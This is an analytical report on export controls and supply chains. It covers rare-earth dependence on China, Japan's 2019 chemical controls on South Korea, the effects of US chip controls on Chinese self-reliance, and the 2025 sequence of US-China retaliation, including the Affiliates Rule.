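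Stockpiles helped Japan at first, and RSIS (2026) reported in February that Japan thought they could cushion a short disruption. By August, more than fifteen years after the first shock, Japan's alternative sources still could not provide a stable supply.

After mining rare earths, producers must separate the elements, make them into metal and alloy, and press and heat the powdered alloy into magnets. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, finds that companies outside China have lost much of the expertise for these later stages. Less Common Metals, in north-west England, is the only company outside Asia that makes rare-earth metal. A country can therefore open a mine and still have to send what it produces to China for processing.

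China is itself vulnerable in heavy rare earths because it imports much of its ore from Myanmar, where fighting has interrupted mining. Chinese magnet makers are also trying to use less of these elements, though Sanderson warns that there may be a physical limit to how far some products can reduce them. Designers elsewhere face similar trade-offs. For example, replacing the rare-earth magnets in an electric car's motor with ferrite ones makes the motor about 30 percent heavier.

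### Japan's controls on South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment of three chip and display materials to South Korea. The materials were hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for printing circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Each licence could take about 90 days. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of countries entitled to simplified export licensing.

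Japan said South Korea's export controls were too weak. South Korea saw the measures as punishment for 2018 court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. As with the rare-earth halt of 2010, the official reason gave the target no clear demand it could satisfy.

South Korea had good reason to worry because it bought more than 90 percent of its photoresist and over 40 percent of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan. Japan exported no hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in August 2019, but it soon began approving licences, and the large Korean chipmakers kept their factories running. The episode therefore comes closer than the rare-earth shock to a test of a warning's effect without a long shortage.

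The Korean government responded as though the next cut-off might be complete. In August 2019 it promised 7.8 trillion won, about $6.5 billion, over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment, and chose 100 products whose supply it wanted to secure. Chipmakers helped local suppliers test products on working production lines. A bad batch of chemicals can ruin many chips, and before the dispute chipmakers had little reason to take that risk.

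The results depended on the material. By 2022 Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports had fallen from about two-fifths to less than a tenth. Korean companies learned to purify more of it themselves, but other imports came from China, so dependence on China replaced some of the dependence on Japan. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and Japan still supplied about three-quarters of South Korea's imports. Some of the rest came from a partly Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. Buying from that plant protects South Korea against Japanese export licensing, but not necessarily against a decision by the parent company.

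Japan lifted the special controls in March 2023, after a new Korean government proposed to compensate the forced labourers through a Korean foundation instead of making the Japanese companies pay. Even if this counts as a concession, it is weak evidence that the controls worked, because it came almost four years after they began and followed a change of president. Japanese hydrogen fluoride producers had meanwhile lost much of the Korean market, which they had supplied without difficulty before the controls.

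South Korea had two advantages that rare-earth buyers lack. Its chemical companies could already make hydrogen fluoride, so they needed to improve its purity and win the chipmakers' approval, which takes months or a few years. It also had some of the world's largest customers for these materials at home. A new magnet plant in Europe or America may have neither a local supply of dysprosium nor a buyer willing to pay extra for magnets made outside China.

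### Programmes since 2025

China's licensing of rare earths in 2025 produced a larger response than the 2010 shock did, and governments have taken on more of the risk. The US Defense Department agreed in July 2025 to invest in MP Materials, lend it money and guarantee a minimum price for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. With that guarantee, China can no longer bankrupt the mine simply by letting prices fall, which was the problem Molycorp faced.

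FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026) puts federal support at $550 million for MP Materials and $1.6 billion for USA Rare Earth, which is developing a mine in Texas and a magnet factory in Oklahoma. Much of the $1.6 billion is a loan, and the government is also taking a stake in USA Rare Earth.

These companies have promised much more output than they were producing when the money was announced. MP Materials plans to raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a new factory due to open in 2028. That would be more than three times the annual rate at which Japan was importing magnets from China in August 2025. In 2024, the last full year before the deal, the company produced about 1,300 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the raw material for magnets, and sold no magnets commercially. USA Rare Earth's Texas mine had no commercial output when the government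 announced its support in January 2026.

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, is more optimistic about the wider group of projects, which includes mines in Australia and Canada and a separation plant in Norway. Camba argues that each use of the rare-earth threat weakens the next, because it persuades governments to pay for alternatives. Japan's experience with light rare earths supports this argument, but Camba's forecast depends on projects reaching their planned capacity by the early 2030s. Camba accepts that heavy rare earths will take longer, because their markets are small and the chemistry is difficult.

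Other countries still refine only small amounts of rare earths, and some shortages are more severe than China's overall share of refining implies. FDD reports that China shipped the United States 333 tons of yttrium in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tons afterwards. Aerospace companies, which use yttrium to protect jet engine parts from heat, have had to ration it.

China also blacklisted both American producers in June 2026. Neither had reported immediate disruption to its operations, but FDD thinks the legal risk might discourage investment in alternative suppliers even if China never enforces the ban abroad.

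Renewed Chinese supply could also discourage investors, because a manufacturer that can buy Chinese magnets again has less reason to sign a long contract with a more expensive supplier. Evenett (2026) finds in *Divide and Rule?* that China shipped more rare-earth magnets in the six months after the truce of late 2025 than in the comparable period of any of the previous four years, though it shared them unevenly among its trading partners. The main argument for minimum prices is that they keep alternative suppliers in business through such periods. Bogmans, Cuadros-Bloch and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Industrial Policy and Supply Chain Bottlenecks in Critical Minerals* that the public cost of such support is large relative to the rare-earth market but modest in absolute terms.

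Stockpiles are quicker to build than mines. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals for American manufacturers, with a loan of up to $10 billion from the government's export credit bank and nearly $2 billion of private money. Some companies have built their own reserves. Camba reports that the Korean carmakers Hyundai and Kia held about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets. A year's supply gives a company time to redesign a motor, but not to open a mine. A government that fills a reserve during a shortage competes with its own manufacturers for the material.

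Under its Critical Raw Materials Act, the European Union aims by 2030 to mine 10 percent of the strategic materials it uses each year, process 40 percent and recycle 25 percent, and to buy no more than 65 percent of any one material from a single outside country. The targets do not bind member states. The first three cover strategic materials as a group, so Europe could meet them while making almost no progress on dysprosium. In February 2026 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, doubted that the bloc would secure its supplies by 2030. It found that efforts to diversify imports had yet to produce tangible results and that many of the projects the EU was counting on would struggle to deliver in time.

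## US chip controls and China's drive to make its own chips

China was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry when the United States began restricting its supply, so American pressure cannot explain all of the industry's progress since then. Even for a single Chinese computer, it is difficult to separate the effect of American pressure from that of China's earlier investment.

### The refused upgrade of 2015

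Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which ran on Intel processors, was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. Its operators wanted to almost double its speed with newer Intel chips. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, linking their machines to nuclear weapons work, and refused to let Intel supply the upgrade.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and used processors designed in China. China would probably have built TaihuLight even without the refusal, although many people saw it as a quick response. The refusal had come only sixteen months earlier, which is very little time to design a processor and build about 40,000 of them into a working computer, and an earlier Sunway machine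 had used Chinese processors in 2011.

The refusal had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2 itself. It gave the computer's operators a reason to finish a Chinese-designed accelerator, which they used to replace some of the Intel chips. It also delayed the upgraded machine, which entered the ranking in 2018, about three years later than planned.

### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE settled a case with the United States over its sales to Iran in 2017. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had misled officials about disciplining the staff involved, and banned American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without American chips and stopped its main operations within a month. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

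The ban lasted only three months, but it showed other Chinese companies that Washington could halt a large manufacturer almost overnight. That spring the state-run Science and Technology Daily began a series of articles on 35 technologies that foreigners could withhold from China.

Huawei was better prepared because it designed many of its own chips. When the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019, Google had to stop providing services for its new phones, and Huawei developed its own operating system. TSMC in Taiwan could still make Huawei's chips until the United States extended its rules on foreign-made goods in 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021.

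In December 2020 the United States also listed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a more advanced generation), so SMIC could still buy many machines that work for both older and newer chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made. SMIC's process was less advanced than the 5-nanometre process TSMC had used, before the cut-off, to make the processor for Huawei's best phone of 2020, but American politicians treated the new phone as proof that the controls had failed.

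### From blacklists to a whole country

The US rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls them the most expansive export control action in decades. Earlier policy had aimed to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead, but the new rules had broader goals. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they were meant to deny China the best AI chips, stop it from designing and making its own, and keep its toolmakers from getting Western components.

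Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that stayed just within the limits, and the United States restricted those too in October 2023. In December 2024 it added controls on advanced memory and more chipmaking tools. The blacklist grew at the same time. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts no more than 25 Chinese additions in any year before 2018, an average of 140 a year since then, and 308 in 2024 alone. The Affiliates Rule later extended the restrictions to many of these companies' subsidiaries.

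Washington then reopened part of the market. In July 2025 it said it would again allow sales of Nvidia's H20, three months after stopping them, and in December it offered the much faster H200. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That reduction matches the increase in performance from the H20 to the H200.

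Beijing did not welcome the offer. Its regulators had already summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20. According to CSIS, the government then told companies not to buy American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap their imports of advanced AI chips. CSIS also quotes a comment that "escaping this chokehold is more important in the long run" than any temporary advance.

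China did not act like a government that mainly wanted the best chips as soon as possible. Its officials seem to have decided that cheap access to Nvidia chips would take customers away from Huawei just as Huawei's own chips were becoming usable. They may also have expected Washington to change its policy again. Either way, the American offer was worth less to China in 2025 than it would have been in 2021, because China had already paid for much of the switch to domestic chips.

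### What China had already planned

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national chip policy to 2014, when the government set up its first state chip fund. In 2015 the government published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that came with a goal of meeting 70 percent of the country's chip needs from domestic production within ten years. Both came before the US ban on ZTE, Huawei's addition to the Entity List and the 2022 export rules. Despite the state funding, China missed the 70 percent goal by a wide margin.

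The size of the funds gives a rough idea of how much the controls added.

| State chip fund | Size | Recent American action |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2014 | 139 billion yuan | None on this scale |
| Second, October 2019 | 204 billion yuan | ZTE ban (2018), Huawei listing (2019) |
| Third, May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | China-wide chip rules (2022 and 2023) |

Plans for the second fund predate the Huawei listing, though the fund looks like a response to it. Bloomberg reported in March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban, that the fund's managers were trying to raise up to 200 billion yuan, almost exactly what they eventually raised.

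The third fund, worth $47.5 billion according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, is more likely to have been a response to American controls. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the controls would account for the remaining 44 billion, or about an eighth of the total. This is a crude projection from two funds, and it leaves out local governments, tax breaks and cheap loans, but it suggests that China would have spent very large sums even without the controls.

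The history of solar panels and electric cars suggests that China would not simply have kept buying American chipmaking tools if there had been no export controls. CSIS compares chipmaking tools with these two industries, in which Chinese companies became world leaders without comparable American controls to push them. Foreign companies sometimes helped. Tesla built up a Chinese supply chain that now also serves its competitors, and many of its early Chinese employees have moved to local rivals. CSIS does not claim that export controls would certainly have prevented this.

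### Customers for Chinese tools

Beijing could fund chip factories, but it could not easily persuade their managers to buy Chinese machines. A faulty machine can ruin weeks of production, and before the controls, managers could buy proven ones from America, Japan or the Netherlands. Chinese toolmakers therefore had few chances to test their machines in real factories and fix the faults. The first state fund did little to change this, because it put most of its money into factories that bought foreign equipment.

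According to CSIS, Chinese-made tools held only about 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market before the allied controls tightened. State support had begun in 2014, but customers showed little interest through 2021. The Chinese share then reached 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. This rapid rise came only after foreign supply became uncertain, which is the best aggregate evidence that the controls changed something.

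Falling imports may explain part of the most recent rise in the domestic share. Suppose China spent $100 on tools in 2024, including $25 on Chinese ones. The domestic share would reach 35 percent if domestic purchases rose by about 62 percent and imports stayed the same, or if domestic purchases stayed the same and imports fell by 38 percent. Some fall in imports was likely because Chinese buyers had stockpiled tools ahead of the rules. But two of the largest Chinese toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, reported sales growth of about 30 and 44 percent in the first half of 2025, so falling imports cannot explain all of the rise.

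Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies. Beijing might have imposed such a rule without the American controls, but it would have been much harder to enforce if managers had expected foreign tools to remain available. The controls made managers more willing to accept inferior Chinese machines, because they might not be able to get foreign ones repaired.

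### Who supplies a blacklisted company

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in the New York Fed study *Securing Technological Leadership?*, tested whether blacklisted companies turn to Chinese suppliers. In a database of business relationships between companies, they identified 92 Chinese organisations on US restricted lists. They compared these organisations with unlisted Chinese companies over the three years before and after each listing.

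One study's estimates imply that a listed company formed 49 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than it otherwise would have. The total number of its suppliers hardly changed, but the Chinese share rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter. Suppliers in US-allied countries also gained, with revenues about 14 to 17 percent higher. The study counts relationships without measuring their importance, so a packaging contract counts as much as a processor contract.

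American suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not blacklisted, ending 50 to 75 percent more of these relationships than comparable exporters did. They also formed fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues put that drop at 60 to 68 percent, though their regression coefficients imply 38 to 41 percent. They think suppliers feared future listings or that an unlisted buyer would pass the goods on. A Chinese company could therefore lose an American supplier because another company was listed, which would give many ordinary private firms a reason to look for a domestic supplier.

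### Did blacklisted companies innovate more?

Blacklisting seems to harm most companies. Albertson and colleagues, at the American research organisation MITRE, compared 149 blacklisted Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, staff by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. It had no clear effect on solvency, so the firms did not seem to be heading for bankruptcy.

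Of the 1,227 Chinese entities the United States had blacklisted, these figures cover only firms that kept publishing accounts for at least three years afterwards, which leaves out any that collapsed quickly. The average firm in the sample had about 640 employees. SMIC, a far larger firm, roughly doubled its revenue in the four years after it was blacklisted. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether a firm had moved business to a new company that was not blacklisted, so some of the revenue counted as lost may only have moved.

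Studies are less consistent on how blacklisting affects innovation. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared blacklisted firms with matched firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* finds that both research spending and patent applications rose among firms on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) also report a positive effect in *Export controls and innovation performance*. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the year after a listing, partly because of government subsidies.

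Research intensity normally means research spending divided by sales, so it can rise because sales have fallen. Albertson and colleagues estimate that revenue drops by 35 percent in the first year after listing. A firm that lost that much revenue could cut its research budget by 24 percent and still report an intensity 16.6 percent higher. The publicly traded manufacturers in the intensity study may have lost less revenue, but a rise in intensity alone does not show that they did more research.

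In the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) find that firms blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than similar firms. The decline was 14 percent after adjusting for citations by other patents. Firms that had worked with American inventors accounted for all of the decline, which was smaller among firms with the most valuable patents. This suggests that losing American collaborators harmed invention more than losing American components, at least in those years.

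Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Yu, Wang and Zhang studied Chinese listed companies from 2010 to 2017 in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* and found that innovation fell at first, while research spending rose in the longer run. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of innovation in China, where local governments have long paid companies to file patents.

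### The suppliers gain

The evidence is much more consistent for Chinese companies that supply blacklisted ones. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, find that American sanctions hurt the targets and the companies that depend on them, while firms further up the supply chain became more productive and produced more original inventions. Cao and colleagues find a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply sanctioned technologies. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that after a customer was blacklisted, Chinese suppliers' share prices rose 3.48 percent and American suppliers' fell 2.93 percent, relative to the changes expected from overall market movements.

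*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the largest effect of this kind, using an older rule. In 2006 the United States proposed restricting exports of 77 product types that might help China's military. After a review, it dropped 18 and controlled the other 59 from June 2007. The paper compared Chinese firms that had been importing the controlled products with firms that had been importing only the dropped ones.

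The affected firms' imports of the controlled products fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from the whole world, so other foreign suppliers did not replace the lost American supply. These firms raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent, and the response came mainly from firms that the state did not own. Among the affected firms' Chinese suppliers, patents related to the controlled products more than quadrupled, though from a low base, while other patents did not rise significantly.

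That is strong evidence that controls speed up a rival's programme, but the comparison has a weakness. American officials chose which products to drop mainly by how useful they were to the Chinese military. China had begun its own "indigenous innovation" drive in 2006, and if that drive favoured militarily useful technologies, it would have increased research on the controlled products even without the controls. The 2007 products were also much easier to copy than a modern lithography machine.

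All these studies compare one group of companies with another. If the ZTE ban frightened every Chinese manufacturer into buying local parts, the comparison groups changed too, and the estimates miss that part of the effect. Most of the samples also come from blacklists or older rules, so they provide little evidence about the China-wide controls of 2022.

### What the controls cost American companies

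A control also fails to preserve a lead if it weakens the companies that hold that lead. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the shares of American suppliers fell by 2.5 percent when the United States listed one of their Chinese customers. Each supplier lost an average of $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion for all 156. In the following years, their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent compared with similar exporters, and they did not make up for the lost revenue with new customers at home or in allied countries.

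However, they did not significantly cut capital investment. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the 30 companies in the main American index of chip stocks and found that the recent controls had no impact on their innovation, judging from research spending, patents and what they told investors. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by modelling a complete loss of the Chinese market, which would leave less revenue for research.

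ITIF's model describes a scenario that has not happened, while the CSIS study covers years when demand for AI chips was soaring outside China, so Nvidia could lose billions of dollars in Chinese sales and still increase its research budget. That would be harder for a toolmaker with a third of its sales in China and no similar boom to replace them.

### Chinese output in 2026

Chinese companies have taken a substantial part of their home market for AI chips from Nvidia, but they remain small worldwide. Forecasts of their output in 2026 depend on which stage of production they consider. Fedasiuk and Torres predict millions of high-end chips based on what China's lithography machines can print, while the estimate of about 300,000 for Huawei's best chips assumes that memory stays scarce. Both could be right, because a processor is not much use for AI without high-bandwidth memory. Two Korean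 companies and an American one make nearly all of the world's supply of this memory, and China's CXMT is trying to join them.

Huawei's chips are also slower. The AI chip plan Huawei published in September 2025 included one chip due in early 2026 with about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips together, which uses more electricity and more of the chips and memory it is short of.

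Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching, cleaning and depositing thin films. They are still furthest behind in lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never allowed its delivery. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

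### Has the gap with TSMC changed?

The controls could have increased how much China makes for itself while lowering the quality of its best products. The evidence that they have sped up Chinese self-reliance includes the growing sales of Chinese tools, the patents of Chinese suppliers and Beijing's cool response to the H200, and it mostly concerns how much China makes for itself. The evidence that they have slowed China includes Huawei's step back from 5 to 7 nanometres, the shortage of memory and China's lack of an EUV machine, and it mostly concerns how good China's best products are.

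For the quality of the best chips, one rough test is how many years SMIC has been behind TSMC at each generation.

| Generation | TSMC in volume | SMIC in volume | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not matched by the end of 2025 | More than 5 years |

The 2023 date refers to Huawei's phone. The last row relies on TechInsights, which took apart another Huawei phone in late 2025 and judged SMIC's newest process to be better than 7 nanometres but still behind other companies' 5-nanometre processes.

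By this measure, SMIC was about four years behind before the controls and is more than five years behind now. That fits a moderate slowdown at the frontier better than a collapse or a leap forward. The controls may not have caused all of the slowdown, since each generation is harder to make than the last, and Intel and Samsung also struggled to keep up with TSMC. The dates also don't measure cost. SMIC has to print each fine layer in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

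Better evidence would be the share of working chips on each SMIC wafer and the price at which SMIC can sell them without a subsidy. If both came close to TSMC's without EUV machines, the case that the controls hold China back would be much weaker. The most useful figures on self-reliance would be the monthly share of each type of chipmaking tool that China buys from domestic suppliers. If the controls caused the switch to domestic tools, it should have happened first for the tools whose foreign supply became uncertain, and private chipmakers should have switched as well as state-owned ones.

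Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 in China would have been another good test. If customers had gone back to Nvidia, it would have shown that demand for Huawei's chips depended on the US controls. Beijing's advice against buying the H200 spoils the test, because a company that stays with Huawei may only be obeying the government.

### Why China stopped announcing its supercomputers

Chinese organisations hold much of this evidence, and they have learned that publicity can harm them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that announcements of Chinese supercomputers frequently led to American sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s. The United States blacklisted the manufacturer Sugon in 2019. In 2021 it added seven more supercomputing organisations to the blacklist, including the centre in Wuxi that runs TaihuLight, a supercomputer China had entered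 in the Top500 five years earlier.

In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the ranking. Pilz and colleagues think the sanctions probably prompted this secrecy, though they have no direct proof. Entry is voluntary, and American companies also keep many of their largest AI systems out of the ranking. But China had powerful new machines it could have entered. A Chinese team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for work on a new Sunway computer that its owners had not submitted.

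Later controls gave Chinese companies more reasons to keep quiet about their chips. A company that runs smuggled chips does not want to advertise them. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. Even a company that bought its chips legally may fear that announcing a large cluster will prompt the next restriction.

China's secrecy about its AI supercomputers is far from complete. Pilz and colleagues found fewer new Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022 but more again in 2024. They estimate that their data cover 10 to 20 percent of Chinese computing power, about the same share as for the United States. In their data, the United States had about 75 percent of total AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had 15 percent.

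Concealment protects individual companies, but it makes American officials more likely to misjudge how well China can replace what they withhold. They may underestimate Chinese engineers and keep making threats that no longer deter China, or overestimate them and tighten controls that were already working. Teardowns of Huawei's products have been one of the few outside checks on China's abilities, and China's blacklisting of TechInsights may make them harder.

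## How US and Chinese controls answered one another, 2018 to 2025

Substitution and concealment make a control less effective, while retaliation makes it more damaging to the country that keeps it. Retaliation between the United States and China usually starts when one government treats the other's restriction as an attack. It then looks for an equivalent target, such as an American chip company in return for a Chinese one. It often borrows a legal form the other government already uses, which makes its own measure harder to condemn. Its response also tends to go further than the original restriction, which gives the other government a reason to retaliate in turn.

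### Slow replies, 2018 to 2024

In 2019 China could do little to respond to the US listing of Huawei beyond customs delays and consumer boycotts, according to Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions. China's own new blacklist stayed empty until 2023. China also imposed no comparable control for months after the US issued its China-wide chip rules in October 2022. In May 2023 it finished a cybersecurity review that shut the American memory maker Micron out of its critical infrastructure, and in July it announced licensing for gallium and germanium. China gave security reasons for both steps, so the evidence linking them to the chip rules is largely their timing. By December 2024 China could respond to new chip controls within a day.

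Meanwhile, the US kept adding Chinese companies to its blacklist. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* counts 264 additions in 2024, fewer than Albertson and colleagues do. Beijing seriously retaliated against few of these listings, so American officials had some reason to think it would tolerate more.

### The moves of 2025

Most of the dates below come from *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Geopolitechs' translation of an account by Cui Fan, a Beijing trade professor who advises China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM). Cui defends Beijing's position, but American accounts agree on the main events.

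| Date | Move | Reason given | Gap | New or prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | US: 34% tariff on Chinese goods | "Reciprocal" trade | – | New tariff policy |
| 4 April | China: equal tariff, rare-earth licensing | National security, for the licensing | 2 days | Licensing list probably ready |
| 13 May | US: warning about Huawei's AI chips | Risk of breaking US export rules | 1 day after the Geneva truce | New guidance on existing rules |
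| 23 May to end of May | US: halts on ethane, chip-design software and aviation parts | Reportedly, slow rare-earth licensing | 11 days or more after the truce | Apparently improvised |
| 12 September | US: 23 Chinese companies blacklisted | National security | 1 month after the truce was extended | New names on an old list |
| 13 September | China: two investigations of US chip trade | Dumping and discrimination | 1 day | Probably prepared |
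| 25 September | China: six American entities listed | For three, military technology work with Taiwan | 9 days after further US listings | New names on existing lists |
| 29 September | US: Affiliates Rule | Evasion through subsidiaries | 4 days | Prepared for months |
| 9 October | China: rare-earth package | National security and non-proliferation | 10 days after the Affiliates Rule | Mostly prepared, with a late addition likely |
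| 10 October | US: threat of a 100% tariff and software controls | China's package | 1 day | New |
| 10 November | Both: one-year suspensions | Agreement between the leaders | 1 month | Negotiated in October |

In April China matched the US tariff increases exactly, first with 34 percent and then with another 91 points after the United States added 91 in two steps. China's rare-earth licences went further because they applied to buyers in every country. MOFCOM had probably drawn up the list before the tariff announcement, since two days is very little time to choose seven elements and define the products that contain them.

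At talks in Geneva on 10 and 11 May 2025, the US and China each agreed to cancel 91 percentage points of their new tariffs on the other's goods, suspend another 24 for 90 days and keep the remaining 10. China also promised to suspend or cancel the non-tariff measures it had taken against the US since 2 April.

The day after they published that agreement, the US Commerce Department said that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world broke American export rules. It soon softened the wording to a warning about risk. According to CSIS, China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely, but Cui mentions only angry statements from MOFCOM. Exports had already fallen steeply under the April licensing, so a foreign buyer would have found it hard to tell a new halt from slow paperwork.

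Washington responded by restricting American exports that China relied on. On 23 May it restricted ethane, a raw material for plastics, and blocked three shipments. By the end of the month it had told three large suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers, and had suspended licences to sell parts and technology to China's state aircraft maker, COMAC. For the ethane and software it used "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on a particular company without a published rule. CSIS sees no clear connection between ethane and national security.

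The two presidents spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators settled the dispute in London four days later. China agreed to approve eligible rare-earth licences, and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions. CSIS says Washington also agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip and promised, at least implicitly, to hold back new export controls on China. The main dispute that autumn was over whether Washington had made that promise.

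The negotiators met again in Madrid on 14 and 15 September, two days after the United States had blacklisted 23 more Chinese companies, 13 of them in the chip industry. Before the talks began, China had responded by investigating the pricing of American analog chips and American treatment of China's chip industry. Pekingnology's *Beijing calls for talks with Washington* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as telling reporters after the talks that China got "the promise of things that won't happen". He did not say which things. The presidents spoke by telephone on 19 September, and ten days later the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule.

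### How the Affiliates Rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security used to add subsidiaries of listed companies to the Entity List one at a time. The Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), instead uses the 50 percent ownership test that the US Treasury already applied to financial sanctions. The rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners, so it can restrict a company even if no single listed owner has half.

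In the bureau's example, two listed companies own shares in Company C. Company A, whose licence applications the bureau presumes it will refuse, owns 35 percent. Company B, whose applications the bureau judges case by case, owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so C falls under the rule, and the bureau applies A's stricter terms to it. It would do so even if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35.

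The rule also applies further down the ownership chain. Company D is half-owned by C, so D falls under A's terms too, although A and B together have only a quarter of the economic interest in it. A company half-owned by D would also fall under those terms, although the listed owners' interest in it would be only an eighth. If B sold one percentage point of C, the automatic restriction would lift from the whole chain, but the bureau would still treat the remaining stakes as a warning sign that an exporter must investigate.

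Exporters carry most of the risk, because the bureau can penalise them even if they break the rule unknowingly. An exporter unsure who owns a customer must find out or apply for a licence. The rule can therefore interrupt sales to companies whose ownership is hard to trace, even if they have no blacklisted majority owner.

The research company WireScreen estimated that the rule added about 20,000 Chinese companies to the 1,300 already covered, Reuters reported (Chiacu, Keidan and Alper). At the 2024 pace of listing, the bureau would have needed about 75 years to add that many by name. Yet the bureau estimated in its suspension notice (Federal Register, 2025) that pausing the rule for a year would avoid only 245 licence applications. Both estimates could be right, because a seller that expects a refusal may drop the customer without applying. The number of applications is a poor guide to how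 much trade a rule stops and an even worse guide to how Beijing would react.

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia quickly became Beijing's main example of the damage. On 30 September, a day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government restricted the control Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had over it. MOFCOM later pointed to Dutch court documents showing that American officials had urged the Netherlands to replace Nexperia's Chinese chief executive so that the company could avoid the rule, according to Pekingnology's *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025). The Dutch government acted within a day, so it was probably not responding to the published rule alone. If MOFCOM described the documents accurately, Washington had discussed the rule with an ally before announcing it.

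### From the October package to the suspensions

MOFCOM immediately called the Affiliates Rule "extremely malicious" and promised to respond. On 8 October the United States blacklisted another 16 Chinese entities. China announced its rare-earth package on 9 October. On 10 October President Trump threatened to impose an additional 100 percent tariff on all Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November.

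Trump and President Xi Jinping expected to meet in South Korea at the end of October. Most of China's new controls were to start on 8 November or 1 December, and Trump's tariff would also begin after the planned meeting. The two governments could therefore make a deal and withdraw most of the threatened measures before enforcing them.

The exchange slowed almost at once. Trump wrote on 12 October that "it will all be fine". MOFCOM promised "resolute measures" if the United States persisted, but did not answer the tariff threat with another export control. The two countries began charging each other's ships port fees on 14 October, but the American fees had been scheduled since April and China introduced its fees in response to them. On 15 October US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told reporters that neither side had implemented its new threats. He hoped to return to "where we were a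 week ago", according to Lawder and Shalal of Reuters.

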